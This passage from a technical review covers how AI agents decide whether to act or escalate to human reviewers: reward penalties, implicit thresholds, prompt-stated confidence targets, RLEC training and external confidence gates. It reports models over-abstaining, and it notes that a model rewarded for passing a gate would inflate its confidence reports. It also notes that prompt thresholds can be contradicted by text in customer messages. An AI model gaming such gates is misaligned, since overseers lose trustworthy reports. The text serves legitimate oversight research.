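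In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train a separate model for each penalty. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and trained on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The model trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Those trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got less than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

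With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.95, so the model should still have answered puzzles it was almost sure to get right. Training had missed a better policy, since abstaining on everything earns 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle under the penalty of 20.

When the developer stopped training also affected how cautious the model was. Around step 80, the model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10%.

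The effect was similar but weaker for a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. With a penalty of 1, about 93% of the answers it gave were right, although the formula sets the threshold at 0.5. Most answers were well above the threshold, so an operator can't infer a model's threshold from the accuracy of its answers.

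An operator who had the whole family of models could regain some control over when the system abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to the next whenever a model abstained. With all five models, the system answered 90.0% of the problems correctly and 10.0% incorrectly. Without the last model, which had no penalty, it answered 88.5% correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and left 4.6% unanswered. The operator can choose which model to stop at, but only from those the developer has trained.

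Developers can also set a threshold through their choice of training labels. For a comparison model, Wei and colleagues changed the correct response to "I don't know" whenever all 256 of the model's attempts at a question had failed. This threshold seems extremely low, since a single success was enough to keep the original answer. Yet the trained model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, though it had answered 83% of them correctly before. Some of this abstention may have been justified, because similar fine-tuning without any "I don't know" labels cut accuracy on these problems to 16%. Either way, the labeling rule was a poor guide to how the model would handle a different kind of question.

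Another method writes the cut-off into the reward. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They rewarded the model for adding "sure" to an answer that at least five of the ten shared, and "unsure", which they count as abstaining, to any other. After training, the five-in-ten threshold remains only in the model's learned behavior. Because the threshold is based on agreement, a model that gives the same wrong answer five times still earns the reward for being sure. An and Xu added a separate reward for correct answers to discourage this.

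### Thresholds that nobody chose

Developers often train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores worse than an abstention, so the threshold is 0. The developer may have wanted only accuracy and never considered when the model should defer.

Wei and colleagues trained a model with a reward that scored abstentions the same as errors, and its abstentions on the factual questions fell from about 8% to almost none. It also answered the most questions correctly, 60.3%, compared with 56.6% for the model trained with a neutral reward for abstaining. A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would have picked the model that almost never abstained.

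Omitting a penalty from training can move the threshold in the other direction. In experiments for *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions refused many more of the answerable ones when it wasn't penalized for abstaining on them, and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A penalty of 0.5 reduced the problem, and a penalty of 1 reduced it further.

In preference training, which developers use to make models helpful, there may be no explicit score for abstaining at all. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. But right answers, wrong answers and deferrals each still receive some average score. If these scores are r, w and d, with d between the other two, the best policy is to answer when

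q > (d − w)/(r − w).

Suppose the people making the comparisons would score a right answer at 1, a deferral at 0 and a wrong answer at −1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If they overlook a quarter of the wrong answers and score them as right, the average score for wrong answers rises to −0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.33. If they overlook half, the threshold falls to 0 and the model never defers, even though none of them wanted that.

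The example shows how preference training could leave an unintended threshold, but there is little evidence that it does so in practice. Mohamadi and colleagues say that preference training can treat abstention as unhelpful, but their experiments don't test this. Wei and colleagues included preference training in their comparisons, using two starting models, each with and without retrieved documents. Abstention rose from 15% to 22% in one of the four cases and changed by less than 3 points in the others. The developers of both starting models had already given them preference training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the first round.

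Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that finished models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. They leave open whether preference training or something else causes the differences. The experiments with rewards establish that training can set a threshold, but it is an inference that preference training set the thresholds of particular commercial models.

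### Measuring an implicit threshold

An implicit threshold is the probability of being right at which a model, given no threshold, escalates half the time. To find it, researchers need to vary that probability and record how often the model escalates. DiSorbo and Ju varied it by putting an accuracy figure in the prompt. For a loan application, the prompt might say that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved, according to a simple statistical model of past decisions. The language model first predicted the outcome, then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

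They ran 250 scenarios for each condition on four main tasks: predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would consider a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. In the basic version, the prompt did not include the cost of errors or reviews. For each of eight models, they fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different stated accuracies and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

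The last column below shows how many times the cost of a review an error would have to cost for each threshold to be right under the cost rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |
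| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. Such a model would usually escalate even if told in the prompt that it was certain to be right.

The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are 38 points apart. An operator who replaced nano with mini and kept the same prompt would get roughly the behaviour that would be right if errors cost a fifth as much. The two Qwen models are 25 points apart, but the larger one is more cautious, unlike in the GPT-5 pair. An operator therefore can't predict a model's threshold from its size or family. Cost information in the prompt and further fine-tuning can move these thresholds, with varying success.

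The figures are rough. All eight models escalated less overall as the stated accuracy rose, but several escalated more over parts of the range, which a straight line can't capture. The method also assumes that the model treats the stated accuracy as correct. If it discounts the figure, the measured threshold will reflect distrust of the prompt as well as caution about errors.

The subject of the decision can matter more than the probability. DiSorbo and Ju gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated between 68% and 98% of these, and removing the accuracy figure made little difference for most of them. Nobody could have predicted this from a threshold measured on loan decisions.

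### Caution and low confidence look alike

The 1,000 cases from the first section show why an escalation rate alone can't separate the two. Suppose Agent A estimates its confidence accurately and has a threshold of 0.75, while Agent B has a threshold of 0.65 but underestimates its confidence by 0.10 in every case. Both escalate the 150 cases with a true probability of 0.70 and the 50 with 0.50.

The two agents behave differently once the operator adds a tool that tells each agent its true probability of being right. Agent A carries on as before. Agent B now compares the true 0.70 with its threshold of 0.65 and handles those 150 cases itself. It is expected to get 45 of them wrong, so the operator ends up with more mistakes even though the agent has better information.

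To separate the two, DiSorbo and Ju also ran the tasks without the accuracy figure and compared the results with each model's escalation curve. If a model escalates 40% of loan decisions without the figure, and its curve shows 40% escalation at a stated accuracy of 85%, it behaves as if it were 85% accurate. This estimate is no more precise than the threshold, because both depend on the same curve.

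By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate, although the models' average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. It was still one of the two most cautious models because its threshold was so high. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated itself by 27 points in one comment-moderation condition. With the same threshold in both, it would tend to escalate too much in the first and too little in the second.

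### When models may abstain freely

Kumaran and colleagues measured each model's own confidence instead of supplying a probability. They asked four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. They used a separate set of questions to rescale these probabilities to match observed accuracy. They then repeated the original questions with abstention as a fifth option and no stated threshold.

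GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose. With the option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence when it had to choose predicted when it would later abstain much better than question difficulty did. Kumaran and colleagues put its indifference point, the confidence level at which it abstains half the time, at about 77%, compared with about 38% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

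The 77% figure depends on the statistical model used to estimate it. Kumaran and colleagues also report a fit that uses only confidence, with an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, which puts the indifference point at about 56% (2.746 / 4.871). The evidence that GPT-4o abstains more when it is less confident is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

The change from abstaining to answering was also gradual. By their estimate, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time when its confidence was 20 points above the indifference point, and would answer about 27% of the time when it was 20 points below. A gate with a threshold of 0.77 would pass every case at the higher confidence and none at the lower. An operator who relies on the model's own disposition gets some needless escalations above the threshold and some risky actions below it.

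Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models. Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. These rates reflect the prompt as well as the training, since the researchers urged the models to be cautious and warned them that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one.

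They also tested whether confidence causes the behaviour by adding patterns associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activity. Its abstention rate was 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

### From test questions to working agents

In both studies of implicit thresholds, the prompt posed a simple choice and offered the option to defer. DiSorbo and Ju's tasks had two possible answers, and Kumaran and colleagues' had four. An agent that edits records or issues refunds often has no such prompt before each action and has to stop and raise the question itself, so a model that escalates readily in these tests might do so less often in that kind of work.

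The models are also small or old compared with those used in current agents. GPT-4o is from 2024, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini are the cheaper versions of GPT-5, from 2025. Kumaran and colleagues required answers without written reasoning, and they say it remains open whether models that reason at length control their abstentions in the same way.

Neither study follows one model through successive updates. The closest comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, from the next generation of Meta's models. The implicit threshold was above 100% for the older model and 92% for the newer one. The two models differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't show what caused the change. But an operator who switched from one to the other and kept the same prompt would have changed the threshold without editing any setting, and would need to measure both models to know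 by how much.

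## A threshold stated in the prompt

An operator can also write the threshold into the agent's instructions. The operator chooses the number, but the model estimates its own confidence, compares it with the threshold and decides whether to defer. An instructed threshold needs no scorer or separate gate, but it works only if the model follows the instruction.

### Confidence targets

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding a sentence of this kind to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. They proposed telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that it gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. By the rule from the previous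 section, answering then raises the model's average score only if q, its probability of being right, is above t. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering gains 0.5 points on average if the model is 95% likely to be right and loses 1 point if it is 80% likely. Unlike a fixed penalty, the threshold appears in the prompt and can change from one question to the next.

The same threshold can take three forms:

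| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) An operator could put any of the three in a prompt, and researchers have tried all of them.

Without a threshold in the prompt, a model's level of caution has to be a compromise, too high for tasks where errors do little harm or too low for tasks where they do a lot. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model could in principle be the best choice at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call the behaviour this requires "behavioral calibration" and note that anyone can audit it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. They left open whether existing models have it.

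### What models do when told a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the four models whose free abstentions the previous section described. They told each model to choose an answer, privately rate the probability that it was right from 0 to 100, and give the answer only if the rating was above T. Otherwise the model had to reply "5", a request to consult an oracle model. This makes the choice closer to an escalation than a plain "I don't know" would be. They ran the same 1,000 questions at eleven values of T, from 0 to 100.

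GPT-4o did respond. It abstained more as T rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. The stated threshold and the model's own confidence had about equally strong effects on its choices. But it did not switch where the prompt told it to. Apart from a small adjustment for the difficulty of the question, the fitted curve puts the point of indifference at

T = 1.80·C − 97.6,

where C is the model's confidence in percent, measured beforehand without the option to abstain. An obedient model would have T = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was indifferent at a stated threshold of about 46%. With a stated threshold of 80%, the same curve has it abstaining on about three quarters of the questions on which it was 80% confident.

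An operator who knew this curve could compensate by writing 46% in the prompt to make GPT-4o switch from abstaining to answering at 80% confidence, or about 64% to make it switch at 90%. This correction works only up to a stated threshold of about 82%, above which the model would abstain more than half the time even if it were certain. The switch would also still be gradual. At 80% confidence and a stated threshold of only 15%, the model would still abstain about 27% of the time.

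Each model would need its own correction. One extra point of confidence should offset a one-point increase in the stated threshold, but it offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B.

Gemma hardly responded to the wording that worked for GPT-4o. It abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases that kept the meaning and the answer format, and they used the most effective one for their main experiment. With a stated threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions. An operator who rewords a prompt may therefore change the effective threshold even if the stated number stays the same.

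Mohamadi and colleagues instead told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points) and asked them to maximise their expected score on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds from 50% to 99%. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. Models tuned for reasoning did no better. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

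Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer, but GPT-4o's behaviour shows that this is too strong as a general rule. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt stated the threshold and spelled out the comparison, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold. The models and questions also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the contrast is due to the wording. Gemma's response to the paraphrases suggests that wording could account for much of it.

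### Stating what errors cost

A business would most naturally set the threshold by stating costs. DiSorbo and Ju told models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. As in the experiments that measured implicit thresholds, the prompt also gave an accuracy figure for the kind of case at hand. The model had to derive the 75% and compare the given accuracy, say 91%, with it. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated below 75% and acted above it.

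| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen barely used the costs unless it could reason at length first. When it reasoned without being given the costs, its predictions were more accurate, but it also escalated less, and the share of correct decisions did not change. GPT-5-mini improved when given the costs alone, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting still allows a little reasoning.

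Even with both aids, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one decision in eight, although the prompt contained everything it needed. The results with extra reasoning rest on 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, and DiSorbo and Ju report this comparison only for a cost ratio of 4. The comparison shows that these models can move towards the right threshold for that ratio, but not whether they would become suitably more cautious if the prompt raised the ratio to 20.

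### Teaching the calculation

Fine-tuning gave much better results over a wide range of ratios. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before deciding. If the prompt gives an accuracy of 91% and an error costs as much as 4 reviews, the model multiplies the 9% error rate by 4 to get an expected cost of 0.36 reviews. This is less than the cost of one review, so the model acts. With a ratio of 20, the expected cost is 1.8 reviews, so it escalates.

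They trained the model on hotel bookings, loans and comment moderation, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and four phrasings of the costs. The model then made nearly every decision correctly, including on film ratings, which were not part of its training. Its one reported mistake was on a case where acting and escalating had equal costs.

When DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the hotel and loan prompts, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. So it had learned the rule but not how to estimate its own chance of being right.

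The 84% overstates how well the model decides, because an invented accuracy does little harm when the ratio is extreme. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so almost any plausible guess leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. When guesses stay between 75% and 85%, the decision also depends almost entirely on the ratio. The threshold is 75% at a ratio of 4 and 87.5% at a ratio of 8, so the model would act on nearly every case at the lower ratio and escalate nearly every case at the higher one. An operator who raised the ratio would see more escalations, but the model would not be selecting the doubtful cases to escalate.

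This limits how useful such fine-tuning is to an operator. If a reliable probability is available for each case, a gate can compare it with the threshold in a line of code. The operator needs the model's help when no such probability is available, and in those cases the fine-tuned model was guessing.

### Why training on random targets failed

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach both the estimate and the rule, because the reward depends on whether each answer is right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, calling the method Explicit Risk Thresholding. For every training question, they drew a random target between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and applied the matching penalty. They trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems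 and tested it on a competition for advanced school students.

The trained model behaved almost the same whatever the target was. It refused too often even at a target of 0, where it should always have answered, and it still gave wrong answers at a target of 1. It made fewer errors as training went on, but the improvement was similar at every target. Wu and colleagues suspected that constantly changing targets made the training signal too noisy, and turned to models that report their confidence and let an external rule compare it with the target.

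He and colleagues found a more specific cause in October 2026. Explicit Risk Thresholding used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores in each group. As the previous section mentioned, this division can remove the effect of the penalty's size. When the penalty depends on the target, the division removes the target's effect too. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, four wrong answers and four abstentions.

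| Target | Score for a wrong answer | Group average | Wrong / abstained, after subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 / +0.5 | −1 / +1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −4.5 | −4.5 / +4.5 | −1 / +1 |

After the subtraction, the push towards abstaining is nine times as strong at the higher target, but the division removes this difference, so the two targets produce identical updates. The same happens in any group with two distinct scores, such as one with only right and wrong answers. In a group of right answers and abstentions, the target has no effect even before the division, because no response incurs the penalty. If all eight responses have the same outcome, the model learns nothing from the group.

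The target can affect training only in the rare groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, so training did little to make the model's answers depend on the number in the prompt.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When He and colleagues put the division back into their own method, which had otherwise worked, the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly the same again. They also doubled the group size for Explicit Risk Thresholding from 8 to 16, so that more groups might contain all three outcomes. This did not help, and it roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses.

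### How RLEC repaired it

RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), a method from He and colleagues, keeps the subtraction and drops the division. This restores the effect of the target, but it also lets the full size of the penalty affect training. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, and at a target of 0.99 a wrong answer loses 99 points. Questions with high targets can then dominate training and make it unstable.

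RLEC therefore multiplies all three scores by (1 − t)^b, where the exponent b controls how much the scores shrink at high targets. Multiplying every score for a question by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better, so answering is still the better choice only when q is above t. Setting b = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, while b = 1 gives a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so no penalty can exceed 1.

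But shrinking the scores weakens the signal that distinguishes the targets. With b = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5 at a target of 0.5 and 0.9 at a target of 0.9, a much smaller gap than between 1 and 9. A model trained with b fixed at 1 failed to distinguish the targets, even without the division. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. He and colleagues chose to raise b steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model learns the distinction first and training becomes more stable later.

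Removing the division seems to matter more than the schedule. Models trained with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 came slightly closer to their targets on average than the model trained with the schedule. The model with the schedule was about one percentage point more accurate when the models had to answer everything. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small may not be reliable.

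### How well the repaired model follows its target

He and colleagues trained models on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions with targets from 0 to 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. For the four-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The models trained with a fixed penalty, with ordinary rewards or with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed as the target rose.

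If these averages described a single set of 100 questions, the model would give about 55 right answers and 26 wrong ones at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. So it dropped more wrong answers than right ones, but its 81% accuracy at the high target was still well short of the 90% the prompt asked for.

Control was finer on competition mathematics, where the abstention rate rose steadily, apart from small fluctuations, as the target increased in steps of 0.01. The accuracy of the answers generally met or exceeded the target. This held for targets up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The training did little harm to general ability. When the RLEC models had to answer every question, their average score across the benchmarks was within about half a percentage point of that of models that had learned from right and wrong answers alone.

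The worst results were on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. The average shortfall was 38 points for the smaller model and 37 points for one with 30 billion parameters. A model whose answers were always wrong would have a shortfall of 45 points, and one that got only about 8% of its answers right at every target would have a shortfall of 38.

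Both models would have scored better on these questions by abstaining on all of them, under a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target. They abstained on some and lost less than models trained with ordinary rewards. But they still gave many wrong answers, presumably because they were far too confident about facts they didn't know. Training had taught them to compare their confidence with the target, which helps only when their confidence reflects how likely they are to be right.

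A small average shortfall can also mislead, because an operator who checks only whether accuracy reaches the target can't tell whether the model adjusts to it. The model trained with ordinary rewards had no shortfall on easy school mathematics because its accuracy there was above every target, without adjusting to any of them. The version of RLEC with b fixed at 1 couldn't distinguish between targets, yet its shortfall was slightly smaller than the final version's when every benchmark counted equally (10.9 points against 11.4).

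### One model or a family of models

He et al. attribute to Mohamadi et al. the view that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every risk preference, and they present RLEC as an answer to it. In the revised version of their paper, Mohamadi et al. make a weaker claim. They report that separately trained models work better for now and call training one adjustable model an open problem.

Mohamadi and colleagues' evidence comes from a model with four billion parameters that they trained on competition mathematics. For each question they drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with the penalty fixed at the average, 3.6, did slightly better. The researchers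 suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training, so the model settled near one compromise threshold. An ideal model trained on the average penalty would have a threshold of about 78%.

The RLEC results show that a model of about the same size can respond much more strongly than this, so lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. He and colleagues' comparison included only one fixed-penalty model, with a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a target of 0.5. It therefore doesn't show whether one adjustable model is as good at each threshold as a model trained for that threshold alone. A fair test would compare RLEC at several targets with a model trained separately for each.

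The diagnosis by He and colleagues may also be incomplete. Mohamadi and colleagues trained their logic-puzzle models with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. If they also used it for the adjustable mathematics model, something else must explain the weak response. One possible explanation is that the prompt stated a penalty, whereas RLEC's stated a confidence level. Another is the choice of questions. The model could solve nearly 90% of them, so many of its answers may have been safe to give at any of the five penalties.

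The failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding is now fairly well supported, because He and colleagues reproduced it on a different mix of training data, although both teams included researchers from ByteDance. RLEC's success has weaker support, because no independent group seems to have repeated it yet, though He and colleagues have published their code. The closest independent test of a single adjustable model, by Mohamadi and colleagues, found only a small effect.

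### Whether this is operator control

The operator controls the number in the prompt as fully as they control a gate's threshold. They can change it without retraining the model, keep it under version control, record which value applied to each case, and use one value for refunds and another for changes of address. But they can't work out the effect of a change from stored scores, as they could with a gate. They have to run the model again with the new number, because the model's response to that number is learned behaviour.

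Such a test needs cases with known answers, which the model processes at several targets. Wu and colleagues give two conditions for each target t. The model should be right on at least a share t of the cases it handles. Of the cases it defers, the share it would have got right should be below t, which the operator can check by running those cases again with a target of 0. The second condition detects a model that defers too often.

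Comparing results at different targets shows whether the target affects the model's decisions. When the target rises, some cases should move to the reviewer, and the model's accuracy on those cases should lie between the old target and the new one. In the first section's example of 1,000 cases, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 moved 300 cases, and the agent was right on 90% of them. If no cases move, or if the cases that move are no more doubtful than the rest, the target isn't working as intended.

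A passed test applies only to the model, wording and kind of case tested. When He et al. trained and ran their larger model with room for longer reasoning, it abstained less on mathematics at a target of 0.9 because it could solve more of the problems. Abstaining less is the right response to better ability, but an operator would still see the reviewers' workload change while the target stayed the same.

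Whoever trains the model holds much of the remaining control. RLEC and the fine-tuning by DiSorbo and Ju both changed the weights of open models. An operator of a closed model can put the same sentence in its prompt, but whether the sentence works depends on training that only the developer or its fine-tuning service can provide. Until someone tests the sentence, the operator can't count on it to set the threshold.

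A threshold in the prompt is also a weak safeguard for an agent that takes actions. It sits in the same context as customers' messages and retrieved documents, any of which may contain text that contradicts it. If the model misapplies or ignores the threshold, it can still make a payment it should have referred to a person, because nothing outside the model checks whether the threshold was met. An operator who wants that check has to obtain a confidence figure for each action and compare it with the threshold outside the model.

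## The model's own confidence report fed to an external gate

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the acting model. The operator asks it how likely its proposed action is to be right, and a gate outside the model compares the answer with the threshold. In this hybrid, the model supplies the estimate, but the operator controls the threshold and the comparison. The method requires neither a second model nor access to the acting model's internal states. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, points out that for many widely used models a verbal report is the only confidence measure available.

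The errors that affect a model's decision also affect its report of its own confidence, so an agent that has misread the refund policy will probably also report high confidence in the wrong refund.

### From report to decision

The agent cannot carry out its own proposal. It first writes the proposal in the usual fixed form and then reports its confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) uses this order in a system for scoring exam answers, where a small model's confidence determines whether a larger one takes over. The small model fills in numbered fields, so it has to write its judgement and reasons before its confidence, which it gives as the probability, from 0 to 100, that the judgement is correct.

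The wording of the question that asks the model for its confidence should stay fixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent questions about the same answer can change the reported confidence enough to alter decisions based on a threshold.

Next, the operator works out how often the model is right at each level of confidence it reports. For example, an operator might have 800 past cases with known answers and a threshold of 0.85.

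| Reported confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy | Gate at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 282 | 94% | act |
| 0.9 | 250 | 195 | 78% | defer |
| 0.8 | 150 | 105 | 70% | defer |
| 0.7 or lower | 100 | 48 | 48% | defer |

The agent proposes a refund and reports a confidence of 0.9. That is above the threshold, but proposals reported at 0.9 have been right only 78% of the time, so the gate uses 0.78 and defers the case. It logs the proposal, the report, the recalibrated figure, the threshold and the result. Across 800 past cases, the gate would have let through 550 with 73 errors using the raw reports, and 300 with 18 errors using the recalibrated figures.

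The operator could get the same decisions by keeping the raw reports and raising the threshold to 1.0. But of the two thresholds, only 0.85 has a meaning in terms of costs. When the developer updates the model, the operator can make a new table and leave the threshold alone.

Each row needs enough cases. With 195 right out of 250, the true accuracy of reports of 0.9 is probably between 72% and 83%, safely below the threshold. With 39 right out of 50, the observed accuracy is the same but the true one could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. Small samples can also put the rows out of order, so that reports of 0.8 seem more accurate than reports of 0.9. A standard method called isotonic regression merges such rows and gives them their joint accuracy. (An operator who needs a guaranteed limit on errors can treat the reports as scores and certify a threshold, as with any other scorer.)

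### What recalibration cannot add

Kumaran and colleagues tested this kind of recalibration on the four models whose abstentions the previous sections described. After each answer, in a separate step, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The average gap between reported confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27. Recalibrating the reports with an isotonic fit on 1,000 other questions reduced the gap to about 0.03 or less.

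The reports were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers scored higher, at 0.63 to 0.75.

The difference greatly affects how well a gate works. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and the AUROC was 0.546 for its reported confidence and 0.746 for its token probabilities. As an illustration, suppose each measure divided the questions into a more confident half and a less confident half.

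| Measure | Accuracy, more confident half | Accuracy, less confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 68% | 59% |
| Token probabilities | 86% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, a gate using the recalibrated reports would defer every question. A gate using the token probabilities would let through half of the questions, and 86% of those answers would be right. Operators who can get token probabilities should test them before relying on the model's reports. Results below suggest that token probabilities may be less useful for models that reason before answering.

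The reports may also reflect the model's own threshold, which would then influence the gate's decisions. Kumaran asked models to answer a question and report their confidence, without mentioning abstaining. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For the four models that answered without reasoning first, the reports generally predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 in AUROC.

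A model whose reports were purely estimates of correctness would produce the same pattern if it abstained whenever its estimate was low. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the reports that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but was close to chance at predicting whether the model was right. The stronger link to abstention also appeared in four reasoning models.

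A low confidence report can reflect the model's tendency to hedge as well as a chance of error. Recalibration adjusts each confidence level to match its average accuracy, but the model's reports still determine which cases fall into each level. The developer's training can therefore influence which cases reach a reviewer, even when the operator sets the threshold.

Some confidence reports contain almost no information. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's numerical confidence reports were 100. Any threshold applied to such reports puts nearly every case on the same side, so it can barely distinguish between them.

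### Rewards that make reports informative

Training can improve the reports if the reward depends on how close they are to the truth. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right, the model reports r, and the penalty is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

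The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when r = q. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.33 if it reports 0.9. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the squared difference is known as the Brier score.

By contrast, a model trained on a reward for passing the gate would have no reason to give different reports for easy and hard cases. If the threshold is 0.85 and the model gets 1 point whenever its proposal goes through, reports of 0.86 and 1.0 are equally good, and both are better than an honest 0.6.

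Penalising errors only partly solves the problem. Suppose a proposal that passes the gate earns 1 point if it is right and loses λ points if it is wrong, while a deferred one earns 0. The model's best policy is to report any number above the gate's threshold of 0.85 when q, the probability that the proposal is right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), and any number below 0.85 otherwise. The reports then show only which side of the developer's cut-off a case is on, so they give an operator no reliable basis for choosing a different threshold later.

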